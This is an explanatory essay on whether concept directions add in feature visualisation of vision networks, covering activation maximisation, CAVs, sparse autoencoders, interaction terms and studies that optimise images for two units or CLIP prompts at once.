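# Additivity of concept activations in feature visualisation

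## Feature visualisation, concept directions and what additivity means

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks a part of the network, starts from an image of random noise, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make that part respond more strongly. The final image suggests what that part detects, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a kind of ball. The technique is also called activation maximisation, a name that comes from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which tested it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images.

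Feature visualisation can target a single neuron or a direction, which is a mixture of many neurons that stands for a concept such as "striped". Directions are vectors, so they can be added. A natural experiment is to add the directions for "striped" and "ball", visualise the sum, and see whether the picture shows a striped ball. A different question is whether the network's response to a striped ball equals its response to stripes plus its response to a ball. People tend to say "concepts add" in both cases, and in at least two others.

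### From an image to a point in activation space

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer, typically by taking a weighted sum and then applying a simple non-linear step. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write everything up to a given layer as a function from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, which takes *n* numbers and returns the activations of *m* units. Below, f(x) means that list of activations for an image x.

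In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) define activation space as the set of all possible combinations of unit activations, with one axis per unit. An image x gives one point, f(x), in this space. A direction u is an arrow in the same space, and the dot product f(x)·u measures how strongly the image activates it. If f(x) = (3, 1) and u = (1, 2), the dot product is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a simple example with two dimensions for colour, where red lies along one axis, blue lies along the other, and purple is their sum, at (1, 1). It takes experiments to find out whether trained networks store concepts this neatly.

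Many vision networks produce a grid of activation vectors for each image. InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet, does so because it runs the same units on every patch of the image, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019). A researcher can study the vector at one position, average the vectors across positions, or join them all into one long vector, as Kim and colleagues do. The choice matters for additivity. If an image has a dog on the left and a cat on the right, the two animals mostly affect different entries of the joined vector, so the entries could add up simply because the animals are far apart.

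### Making the picture

Erhan and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem. Keep the network's weights fixed, let h(x) be the activation of the chosen unit, and look for

x* = arg max h(x), over images x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values, since otherwise the optimiser could often raise the activation just by making the pattern more intense. The quantity to maximise is called the objective. Gradient ascent starts from an image of random pixels. At each step it computes how a small change to each pixel would change the objective, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and rescales them. It stops when the objective no longer rises much. The problem is non-convex, so there may be many local peaks, and gradient ascent is not guaranteed to reach the highest. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were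 surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. The standard objective for visualising a direction v rather than a unit is f(x)·v.

This plain version works poorly on larger networks. Olah and colleagues got images full of high-frequency noise, which activated the unit strongly but looked like nothing in particular. The remedy is an image prior, a constraint that keeps the picture closer to natural images. A weak prior might penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, scale and rotate the image at random before each step, so that the search favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* ran for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees, and adjusted spatial frequencies rather than raw pixels. A strong prior restricts the search to the outputs of a generator trained on real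 images. This makes the pictures much more realistic, but it becomes hard to tell which parts reflect the network under study and which reflect the generator.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express this trade-off as a formula. Among all distributions of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to the distribution of natural images. The solution multiplies the natural probability of each image by exp(βs(x)), where s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly it counts. When two concepts are targeted at once, an image containing both becomes likely only if its activation is high enough to offset its rarity among natural images. Even if a network responds to a striped elephant as hoped, a strong prior could still prevent the visualisation from showing one.

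### Where concept directions come from

The simplest concept direction is the axis of a single unit. But single units are not always good concept directions. For example, Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

A concept activation vector (CAV) is instead derived from examples. Kim and colleagues collect images that contain a concept, such as striped objects, along with a set of random images. They run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier to separate the resulting activations. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary. CAVs are mainly used to score how sensitive a class prediction is to a concept, but Kim and colleagues also optimised images for several of them, including knitted texture and corgis, and judged that the patterns matched the concepts. A set of random images will also produce a CAV, so obtaining one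 is little evidence that the network represents a meaningful concept.

A CAV that detects a concept perfectly may still not be a vector that adds the concept. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, discusses a toy code for coloured shapes from which a linear classifier could predict "red", although the code has no "red" feature. Suppose a layer has separate units for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The sum of the two red units detects red without error. But recolouring a blue square red moves activity between the two square units, while recolouring a blue circle red moves it between the two circle units. These are different changes, so no single vector means "add red". We can call the vector that best detects a concept its detecting direction, and the change in activations when the concept appears its writing direction.

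A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has both kinds. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions without any labels. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train it on the activations of a vision model. With a for one activation vector, the two steps are

z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec.

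The first step turns a into a longer list z, and the second computes an approximation â of a from z. Training minimises the squared error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the size of the entries of z. The penalty pushes most entries to zero for any given input. The rows of W_enc act as detecting directions and the columns of W_dec as writing directions. One of the dictionaries that Stevens and colleagues trained has 24,576 entries, including one that responds to Brazilian flags, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to such entries, as earlier work did to single units.

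*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating an SAE's dictionary as the only correct set of features. An SAE rebuilds every activation as a sum because its second step can only add. But its first step is non-linear, so the code for an image with two concepts need not be the sum of the codes for each, even if the reconstruction is accurate.

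### Four claims

Let u be a direction for concept A and v a direction for concept B. "Concepts add" can then mean any of these:

1. The image claim: an image optimised for u + v shows both A and B.
2. The activation claim: the activation of an image with A and B is the sum of the activations for A and for B.
3. The steering claim: adding both u and v to an activation makes a model generate or report both concepts.
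4. The output claim: the effects of A and B on the model's output, such as its score for "zebra", add up.

Olah and colleagues illustrate the image claim by adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, which produces a black-and-white mosaic. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the activation claim, that the representation of a conjunction is the sum of the representations of its parts. They trace this to a 1990 definition by Paul Smolensky. The activation claim doesn't strictly require one direction per concept. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) allows each concept to contribute a vector from a space of several dimensions, which would suit something like hue, and the contributions still add.

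The steering claim concerns images made without optimising pixels. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) take the activations of a real photograph, move them along one or more SAE dictionary directions, run the remaining layers, and use a separate decoder to turn the result back into an image. The output claim concerns the network's final numerical outputs, regardless of how the images look.

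### The objective adds in every network

For any image x,

f(x)·(u + v) = f(x)·u + f(x)·v.

This is the distributive law of arithmetic. Once x is fixed, f(x) is a list of numbers, so the equation holds however non-linear the network is, and even if it is untrained. It is therefore no evidence about how a network represents two concepts that their combined objective is the sum of the objectives for each.

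The image claim concerns the image that maximises the sum, which may not score highly on both terms. Write M(u) for the highest value of f(x)·u over all permitted images. Then M(u + v) ≤ M(u) + M(v), with equality only if a single image is best for both directions. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, give an extreme case in which pointy(x) = x and rounded(x) = −x. The sum is zero for every x, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow, and no input is both pointy and rounded.

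Some researchers use an objective that isn't additive. Carter and colleagues multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between f(x) and the target direction. Take u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and compare an image with activation (1, 1) to one with activation (2, 0). The dot product with u + v is 2 for both images. Multiplying by the cosine once leaves the first image at 2 but lowers the second to about 1.41. The objective itself therefore favours images that activate both directions.

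### The interaction term

The activation claim needs a more careful statement, because f(x) is rarely zero for an empty image. Units have resting values, and backgrounds activate them too. The sum f(A) + f(B) counts that baseline twice, whereas f(AB), the activation of the image with both concepts, counts it once. The interaction term corrects for this:

I(A, B) = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(blank).

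"Blank" is the same scene with neither concept. The formula compares the change that A makes when B is present, f(AB) − f(B), with the change that A makes alone, f(A) − f(blank). If the two changes are equal, I(A, B) is zero and the concepts are additive.

For example, take a layer of three units and an image with an amount a of concept A and b of concept B. Unit 1 computes 1 + 2a, unit 2 computes 3b, and unit 3 computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is zero unless both concepts are present.

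| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(blank) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f(A) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| f(B) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| f(AB) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| f(A) + f(B) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| I(A, B) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The plain sum is wrong for units 1 and 3. The error in unit 1 comes only from counting the baseline twice, so it does not appear in the interaction term. The error in unit 3 remains because that unit responds to the combination itself.

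The baseline need not be empty. Klindt and colleagues propose that f(elephant) + f(pink ball) − f(ball) ≈ f(pink elephant). This means that the interaction between "pink" and "elephant" is about zero when the baseline is an ordinary ball.

### Why no claim entails another

In the three-unit example, let u be the axis of unit 1 and v the axis of unit 2, and let a and b range from 0 to 1. The objective for u + v is 1 + 2a + 3b, which is highest when both concepts are fully present, so the image claim holds although the interaction term is not zero. The image claim can also fail when the activations add exactly. Suppose unit 3 is removed and the image has limited room, so that a + b can be at most 1. Giving all the room to B raises the objective by 3, while giving it all to A raises it by only 2, so the best image is all B. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) found a similar effect in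 *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. When they simply added a second neuron's objective, one neuron often dominated the search.

Steering sets the activation to f(x) + u + v directly, which leaves open how the later layers will respond to it. A model that outputs only its highest-scoring object will output one concept even if its activations add perfectly. A decoder may draw both concepts from an activation that no real photograph would produce. Steering then succeeds even though the activation claim fails, and an optimiser may never find an image that produces that activation.

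Similarly, additive activations don't guarantee additive outputs, and outputs can be additive when activations are not. Carter and colleagues note that in InceptionV1, the class scores depend linearly on the activations only in the last layer before the classifier. Additive activations in that layer therefore give additive scores, but not necessarily additive probabilities. For example, if a yes-or-no score starts at 0 and each concept raises it by 2, the standard logistic formula gives probabilities of 0.50 for the blank image, 0.88 for either concept alone and 0.98 for both, an interaction of −0.28. Conversely, a score that depends only on units 1 and 2 of the toy layer is exactly additive, because the whole interaction is in unit 3.

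## Images optimised to activate two units at once

One way to test the claim about images is to optimise an image for the sum of two units' activations, but it is hard to decide what counts as showing both concepts. Suppose one unit responds to goldfish and the other to bramblings, which are small finches. The image could show a goldfish and a brambling in different places (both objects present), a single brambling with the colour of a goldfish (an attribute applied to an object), or one animal with a beak and fins (a hybrid). Any of these might activate both units strongly, but someone who expects the sum of two animals to be two animals would accept only the first.

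### Adding a second class unit

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues optimised images to activate two units at once in CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Each unit in its last layer gives the score for one class. They used a separate generator network as a strong image prior, trained to reconstruct photographs from activations in CaffeNet's sixth layer. The generator turned a code y into an image G(y), and the optimiser adjusted the code instead of the pixels, keeping every entry within a range computed from real photographs.

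To illustrate how one unit often dominates a plain sum, they describe a "bell pepper" unit that is easier to activate than a "candle" unit: the final image is all bell pepper, without any candles. They therefore added a penalty for unequal activations. With h₁ and h₂ for the two units, the code to find is

ŷ = arg max [h₁(G(y)) + h₂(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ − γ|h₁(G(y)) − h₂(G(y))|].

The λ term keeps the code small, and γ sets the cost of activating one unit more than the other.

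The toy layer from the previous section, where unit 1 computes 1 + 2a and unit 2 computes 3b, shows the effect. If a + b must equal 1, the all-B image has the highest plain sum, 1 + 3 = 4. An image with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 activates both units at 1.8, for a sum of 3.6. The penalty subtracts 2γ from the first image's score and nothing from the second's, so the mixed image scores higher whenever γ is above 0.2.

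The penalty helps get both concepts into the picture, but the picture no longer maximises the sum. A good result shows that some image activates both units to a similar degree. It doesn't show that optimising for u + v would have found that image, and the bell pepper example suggests that it often wouldn't. Equal activation is also only a rough measure of equal visibility. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues studied single units and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

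They describe four kinds of result from the version with the penalty:

| Kind of result | Units | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Blend into a plausible object | goldfish + brambling | a red brambling |
| | spider monkey + brambling | a yellow spider monkey |
| Blend into an unreal object | gazelle + brambling | a brambling with gazelle horns |
| | scuba diver + brambling | a brambling underwater |
| Scene with both | dining table + brambling | a brambling sitting on a dining table |
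| | apron + brambling | an apron with a brambling printed on it |
| New facet of one unit | American lobster + candles | people eating a lobster |
| | prison + candles | a prison at night, seen from outside |

The red brambling is an object with an added attribute, the goldfish's colour, and the image contains no goldfish. The brambling with horns is a hybrid. In the underwater brambling, the "scuba diver" unit seems to have contributed the water but no diver. The dining table is the clearest case of both objects being present.

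The lobster and prison images are harder to classify. Photographs of candles often show meals or dark rooms, so the "candles" unit probably responds to those settings too, which would explain the dinner in the lobster image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports a similar effect in images optimised for a single unit. Some of the images for CaffeNet's "grocery store" unit looked like rows of fruit, and the network's top label for two of them was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. High scores on two class units therefore don't guarantee that an image shows two objects, because one subject can activate both units strongly.

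The examples are also a narrow sample. About 30 of the images pair "brambling" with another class and about 30 do the same with "candles", out of 499,500 possible pairs among a thousand classes. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't count how often each kind of result occurred. They present the method partly as a way to make art, note that judging art is subjective, and leave many of the images for readers to interpret.

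A strong generator might also be responsible for some of the composition, since a bird on a table looks more like a real photograph than a bird merged with a table. One test of the generator's influence used three more networks, each trained on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. The altered photographs had shuffled quarters for the first network, swapped colour channels for the second, and blur for the third. With the same generator as before, the pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, falsely coloured or washed out, so the generator doesn't turn everything into a normal photograph. But the test optimised pictures for one unit at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the arrangement in a two-unit picture comes from the generator.

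### Neuron arithmetic and interpolation

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimised images for hidden units of GoogLeNet, using a much weaker prior and no generator. Adding two units produced a black-and-white mosaic, which reminded them of vector arithmetic in word embeddings and generative models. In the terms used above, this is an attribute applied to an object. The two are easy to combine because a mosaic can lose its colours and keep all its tiles. The result is therefore weak evidence about a pair such as "lobster" and "candles", where each concept has to occupy its own part of the image.

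They also made sequences of images that pass gradually from one unit to another. For a position t between 0 and 1, the objective is

(1 − t)·h₁(x) + t·h₂(x).

The objective includes only the first unit at t = 0 and only the second at t = 1, and at t = ½ it is half the plain sum. If the optimiser made each image separately, an eye or a ball might appear in the top left corner of one and the bottom right of the next. To make the sequences look better, Olah and colleagues added a small alignment term, which rewards images for having similar activations in lower layers. They also built each image from a shared part and a part of its own. The shared part helped objects line up, while the separate part let the optimiser vary each image freely.

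These additions make the sequences easier to read, but the alignment term rewards a middle image for resembling the others. It might therefore produce a smooth transition from fur to feathers even if an image optimised for the plain sum would show only fur. The sequences are best taken as illustrations of what can activate both units, and are poor evidence that the network's own representation changes smoothly between the two.

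Olah and colleagues wrote that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist. In their experience, random directions in activation space often looked interpretable, though less often than single units did, and they picked the random directions in their figure by hand. They also pointed out that interpolation covers a small number of directions, whereas hundreds interact in a real network. Even 100 directions make 4,950 pairs, not counting any effects that need three or more directions. At the end of the article, they listed the interaction of neurons among the important open problems.

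### Starting from a blend

An optimised image may show only one concept because no good mixture exists, or because the search never came near one. One way to investigate this is to start the search at a mixture. Nguyen and colleagues did so in a supplement to their work on facets, which are the different types of image that activate the same unit. They grouped the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters and picked two images at random from different clusters. They averaged the two in different proportions to make eight intermediate images, and ran activation maximisation from each. The network was again CaffeNet, and a weak prior smoothed the image and shifted it at random.

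The reported examples cover three classes. For "ostrich", one starting photograph showed a large head against a blue sky and the other showed ostriches far away on a plain. The results resembled one photograph or the other and didn't combine them. For "fishing reel", the results showed either a fisherman against water and sky or fish on grass. In the fish pictures, the optimiser added more fish, although the unit is meant to detect reels. For "bell pepper", the optimiser started from blends of two photographs, one of a stuffed pepper and one of a cut-open pepper, and seemed to produce a whole pepper, which was in neither photograph.

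Nguyen and colleagues suggest that because whole peppers are more common in the training data, they may have a larger basin of attraction, meaning that searches from more starting points end at whole peppers. The researchers also consider that the network may never have linked the stuffing with bell peppers.

The test has limited bearing on images optimised for two units. Both photographs belonged to the same unit, which one pure facet can fully activate, so nothing in the objective favoured keeping the other. An objective with two units does favour keeping both, particularly with the balance penalty, and hybrids like the horned brambling do appear. The test does show that half-and-half images aren't stable by default, since the optimiser started with one and moved away from it.

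### Alternating between two labels

In *DAM*, Tan (2024) applied activation maximisation to three-dimensional shapes. The network was PointNet, which classifies point clouds (sets of points that trace an object's shape). It was trained on ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed models in 40 categories. The prior was a diffusion model, which starts from random points and removes noise over 250 steps. At each step, Tan also moved the points in the direction that raised PointNet's log-probability for the target class.

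The diffusion model takes exactly one class label as input. To target two classes, Tan used the first label at even steps and the second at odd steps, for both the diffusion model and the classifier's gradient. This produced fused objects: a flat car body with wings on both sides, a table with a backrest, and a cone with the top of a bottle.

Alternating between the two classes in small steps roughly maximises the sum of their log-probabilities. This sum is higher when the probabilities are balanced: two probabilities of 0.5 give ln 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −1.39, while 0.99 and 0.01 give about −4.62. This makes it hard for one class to dominate, so the fused shapes don't contradict the bell pepper result, which came from raw class scores.

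It's less clear that the classifier produced the fusion. Tan takes the shapes as side evidence of which features represent each class for the classifier. But the diffusion model also receives both labels, and might put wings on a car without guidance from PointNet. Tan doesn't report a run with two labels and no classifier guidance, which would separate these influences. Tan also doesn't report a success rate for two labels. For single labels, the classifier assigned only 61.5% of the generated shapes to the intended class.

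### Inverting CLIP embeddings

Newer work often replaces class units with text. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. Inverting CLIP means optimising an image until its embedding points in nearly the same direction as a text embedding. The target can be any phrase, so an experimenter is no longer limited to 1,000 classes.

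Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, maximised the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. They used a fairly weak prior, randomly rotating, shifting, scaling and recolouring the image at each step and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. They made most of their images with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, using 3,400 steps for each. They report that the model blends concepts well, with examples such as a panda as a mad scientist and a snail made of harp. However, the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog.

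Each of these images was optimised to match a single prompt. The text encoder had already combined "panda" and "scientist" before the image optimisation began. The panda image therefore shows that an image can match the embedding of the whole phrase, but not that this embedding equals the sum of the embeddings of its parts, or that optimising for the sum would give the same picture.

The same paper comes closest to reporting a success rate for combined concepts, although Kazemi and colleagues collected the data to study gender bias. They took ten descriptions of people, such as "a mechanic in the busy auto repair shop", and added "male" or "female". They made 100 images for each version and had a different CLIP model classify them as men or women. With "female", all 100 images for every description were classified as women. With "male", between 98 and 100 were classified as men. This is strong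 evidence that the added attribute appeared in the images, but the classifier checked only for gender, so an image could count as a female mechanic with no sign of a repair shop. The second CLIP model may also share some of the first one's errors, which human raters would not.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, did add separate targets. Their objective is a weighted sum of cosine similarities,

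Σᵢ wᵢ cos(f(x), uᵢ),

where each uᵢ is the embedding of a different text. With one CLIP model and two equal weights, this is precisely a search for the sum of two directions. Rescale the image embedding and both text embeddings to length 1, and write them f̂, û₁ and û₂. The cosine is then just the dot product, so the objective is f̂·(û₁ + û₂). Rescaling also prevents one concept from winning through sheer size. If the two texts are 60 degrees apart, an image that points exactly at one of them scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while an image that points halfway between them scores about 0.87 + 0.87 = 1.73. The midpoint wins, provided that some image can produce it.

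Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradients of three CLIP models. As a prior, they built each image from layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, and optimised the layers together, with random shifts and added noise. In one example, they combined a prompt for a detailed photograph of Cambridge with the prompt "winter night". They show four runs, which they describe as reliably producing Cambridge architecture with a winter atmosphere. This is the best recent illustration of the image claim, but the pair is again favourable, because "winter night" mostly changes a scene's light and weather, much as "black and white" changes a mosaic.

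They used negative weights to discourage other ways an image can score highly on a sum. In the Cambridge example, they subtracted 0.6 times the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition" because CLIP otherwise tends to write out the requested content as words. For a gallery of 18 images, they also subtracted similarity to "multiple exposure" to stop the optimiser from overlaying images. An image with the words "lobster" and "candle" written on it, or with two faint scenes overlaid, might score well for both concepts, though it would be odd to call it a picture of both.

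The encoder matters as well as the prior. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares ordinary CLIP encoders with robust ones, which resist small, misleading changes to the pixels. With a simple optimiser that started from a noisy grey image, the ordinary encoders produced mostly noise, while the robust encoders produced clearly recognisable features of the prompt. So if a two-concept target yields noise, an experimenter first needs to check that each concept works alone with the same encoder and prior.

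### Success rates for random pairs

None of these studies drew pairs of concepts at random and counted how many worked, or asked people who didn't know the targets what they saw in the images. The evidence for the image claim is therefore mostly hand-picked examples, which probably favour pairs that combine well. They show that optimising for two targets can produce an image of both, but not how often it does.

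Summed objectives are still in use despite this gap. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) finds the neurons behind a particular prediction and optimises one image for the plain sum of their activations. Its prior fixes the magnitude of each spatial frequency, so only the phases are optimised. The objective has no balance term, so the image could reflect one neuron much more than the rest. The neurons all contribute to the same prediction, so they may be easier to activate together than two arbitrary concepts. Other recent work avoids the problem by visualising one direction at a time, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) does for CAVs of six concepts, including cars, cats and horses.

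A suitable way to measure recognition already exists for single concepts. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for over 100 words and phrases from Gemma 3 4B, a model that processes both text and images. They then optimised an image for each direction at seven different layers, using a multi-resolution prior adapted from Fort and Whitaker's. They asked GPT-5, which played no part in the optimisation, to name what each image showed, ten times per image. When the question named the category, such as "animal", GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations at layer 1. Without that hint, only the animals were reliably recognisable.

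Rates like these would provide a baseline for testing pairs. If half of all single concepts are recognisable, and each concept in a pair is recognisable independently of the other, both would be recognisable in only a quarter of the images, even without interference. A rate of 20% for pairs would then be close to the baseline, while 2% would suggest that the concepts interfere with each other.

Parts of the procedure would have to change, however. Wybitul and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, which would not let raters name a second object. Their objective also gives extra weight to the centre of the image to encourage a single object there. For pairs, raters would need to list everything they see and say whether it forms two objects, one object with an unusual attribute, or a hybrid. The result would still be a lower bound because, as Wybitul and colleagues note about single concepts,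 an unrecognisable image may only mean that the optimiser failed to find a better one.

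## Why an optimised image may fail to show both concepts

A network may represent two concepts well even if an image optimised for both shows only one. The bell pepper image with no candles is an example, and simple arithmetic can reproduce this result.

### Dividing up a limited image

Suppose, as before, that concepts A and B take up shares a and b of an image with limited room, so a + b = 1. The limit could be on area, contrast or anything else the image prior restricts. With a linear objective such as 3a + 2b, the best image again contains only one concept, in this case A.

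Now suppose that each response levels off as its concept fills more of the image:

3√a + 2√b.

At the best split, moving a little room from one concept to the other gains as much as it loses, so the two slopes are equal: 3/(2√a) = 2/(2√b). This gives b/a = 4/9, so a = 9/13 and b = 4/13. The image now shows both concepts, with a total of √13, or about 3.61, compared to 3 for an image of A alone.

Both objectives are exact sums, so the difference comes from how each response grows, not from additivity. A square root rises very steeply near zero, so the best image always includes at least a trace of B. The size of that trace depends on the relative scale of the two responses. With 30√a + 2√b, the best share for B is 1/226, or less than half a percent, which a viewer would probably miss.

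The response to a concept can also grow at an increasing rate as the concept fills more of the image, as in 3a² + 2b². A alone then scores highest, and the mixture with a = 0.4 scores lowest, at 1.2. Gradient ascent moves towards A if it starts above a = 0.4 and towards B if it starts below. A search that starts at a = 0.3 therefore ends with an image of B alone, which scores 2, although an image of A alone would score 3.

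One remedy is to divide each response by the highest value it reaches alone. This turns the square-root objective into √a + √b, which is highest when the image is split equally between the concepts. But it turns the first objective into a + b, which equals 1 for every split and so doesn't favour a mixture. Equal scales therefore guarantee a balanced image only if each response grows more slowly as its concept takes up more of the image. An experimenter would need to measure this growth to predict which case applies.

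### Objectives that favour balance

Another remedy is to multiply the dot product by the cosine, as Carter and colleagues do. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the target be t = (u + v)/√2. Suppose one image has activation 3 along u and 0 along v, while another has 1.5 along each. The dot product with t is about 2.12 for both images, but multiplying by the cosine lowers the first score to 1.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

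Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, a method for finding concept directions without labels, write out the general form of this "dot-cossim" objective. For a concept direction w, it is

x* = arg max [ (f(x)·w) × (f(x)·w) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖w‖) − R(x) ],

where R(x) penalises unnatural images. Raising the cosine to a power p makes the preference for balance stronger. A balanced image with activation s along each direction then beats an image with activation L along only one of them whenever s is greater than L/2^(1 + p/2). For L = 3, the balanced image needs more than 1.5 along each direction with the plain dot product, more than 1.06 with p = 1, and more than 0.75 with p = 2.

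One drawback of using the cosine alone as the objective, as in *Probing the Probes*, is that the strength of the activation does not affect the score. An image with activation 0.01 along each direction scores as well as one with 1.5 along each.

The length ‖f(x)‖ also depends on activations along every other direction in the layer. Suppose the balanced image needs some scenery to connect its two objects, and the scenery adds an activation of 3 along a third direction, perpendicular to the others. The dot-cossim score falls from 2.12 to about 1.22, below the one-sided image's 1.5. An objective designed to encourage both concepts can therefore score a natural scene containing both lower than a one-sided image.

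The formula also squares the dot product, so an image whose activation points away from w can score as highly as one whose activation points towards it. This can't happen in *CRAFT*, where activations and directions have no negative entries. CAVs usually have negative entries, so an experimenter who uses this objective with CAVs should set negative cosines to zero.

### What the prior and the search contribute

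A strong prior can produce a combination of concepts that the network's response does not favour, or rule out one that the network would respond to. The formula from Zhou and colleagues, which multiplies an image's natural probability by exp(βs), gives an estimate of the second effect. If images with both concepts are 1,000 times rarer than images with one, the combined image is the more likely result only if its βs is higher by more than ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

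Weak priors are also biased. *Feature Visualization* notes that penalties on high spatial frequencies suppress real edges along with noise. Such a penalty could remove the fine stripes from a striped ball but leave the ball intact, even if the network responds to both.

A concept may be missing from an optimised image only because the prior was too weak to make it recognisable. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised still images for seven brain regions predicted by TRIBE v2, a model of how the human brain responds to video. They used a weak prior and no learned generator, so that a face in the result could not simply come from the generator. For a region that prefers faces, they still got eyes, noses and jaw outlines. For a region that prefers places, all five runs produced parallel lines, which they declined to call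 scenes or architecture, although the predicted activation was well above that for random noise. A generator might have turned the same target into a recognisable building.

The search itself can also fail, because gradient ascent may stop at a local peak. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the user must also choose the step size and when to stop. *Feature Visualization* explains that adjusting spatial frequencies instead of pixels leaves the peaks in place but stretches or shrinks the regions from which the search reaches each one, so the same starting point can lead to a different peak. Bladon and Bent found that, with the same network and target, optimising coarse structure before fine detail raised a measure of how selectively an image activated the face region, from 3.59 to 13.33.

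### Directions that carry more than their label

So far, u and v have stood for exactly what their labels say. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied CAVs that don't. They call the CAV v₁ of one concept entangled with a second concept if

f(x⁺)·v₁ > f(x⁻)·v₁

for every image x⁺ that contains the second concept and every image x⁻ that doesn't. The CAV then responds to both concepts, whatever its label.

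Each image in the Elements dataset contains simple shapes of controlled colour and texture. Networks were trained on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the concept activation vectors (CAVs) for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, all red shapes were triangles, and the two CAVs had a small positive similarity. In the third, every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. An image optimised for "red" in the third network could well show a red triangle, so an experimenter who then added the "triangle" direction could not attribute the triangle to the addition.

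Entanglement can also make concepts cancel. Each shape in Elements has one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarity, so the "red" CAV also represented "not blue" and "not green". As an extreme case, suppose that the CAVs for red, green and blue all have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three vectors sum to zero, so red plus blue equals minus green. Optimising for that sum would produce an image with as little green as possible, but the image would not have to contain red or blue.

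CAVs can also encode position. When Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on images with the concept only on the left, the vectors' largest entries corresponded to the left side of the image. Optimising an image for two CAVs trained on photographs of centred objects might therefore push both objects into the centre, where they would overlap, even if the network would respond to them side by side.

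In natural photographs, the hidden content of a CAV is often background. *Probing the Probes* tested this on ResNet50, an image classifier, with 148 kinds of object. For each object, the researchers trained an ordinary probe (a classifier) on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, using images without the object that the first had wrongly accepted as its positive examples. The second probe for horses, for example, had no labelled examples of horses but was tested on detecting them in new images. The second probes had an average accuracy of 74%, compared to 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The CAVs of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

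Part of the 74% might come from the concept itself if the labels missed some objects, but the visualisations suggest that background matters a great deal. Images optimised for the ordinary "car" CAV contained road and vegetation. Subtracting the component that this CAV shared with the second probe's CAV made the road and vegetation much less prominent. Images optimised for CAVs trained to match the object's outline also showed boats with less water and horses with less grass.

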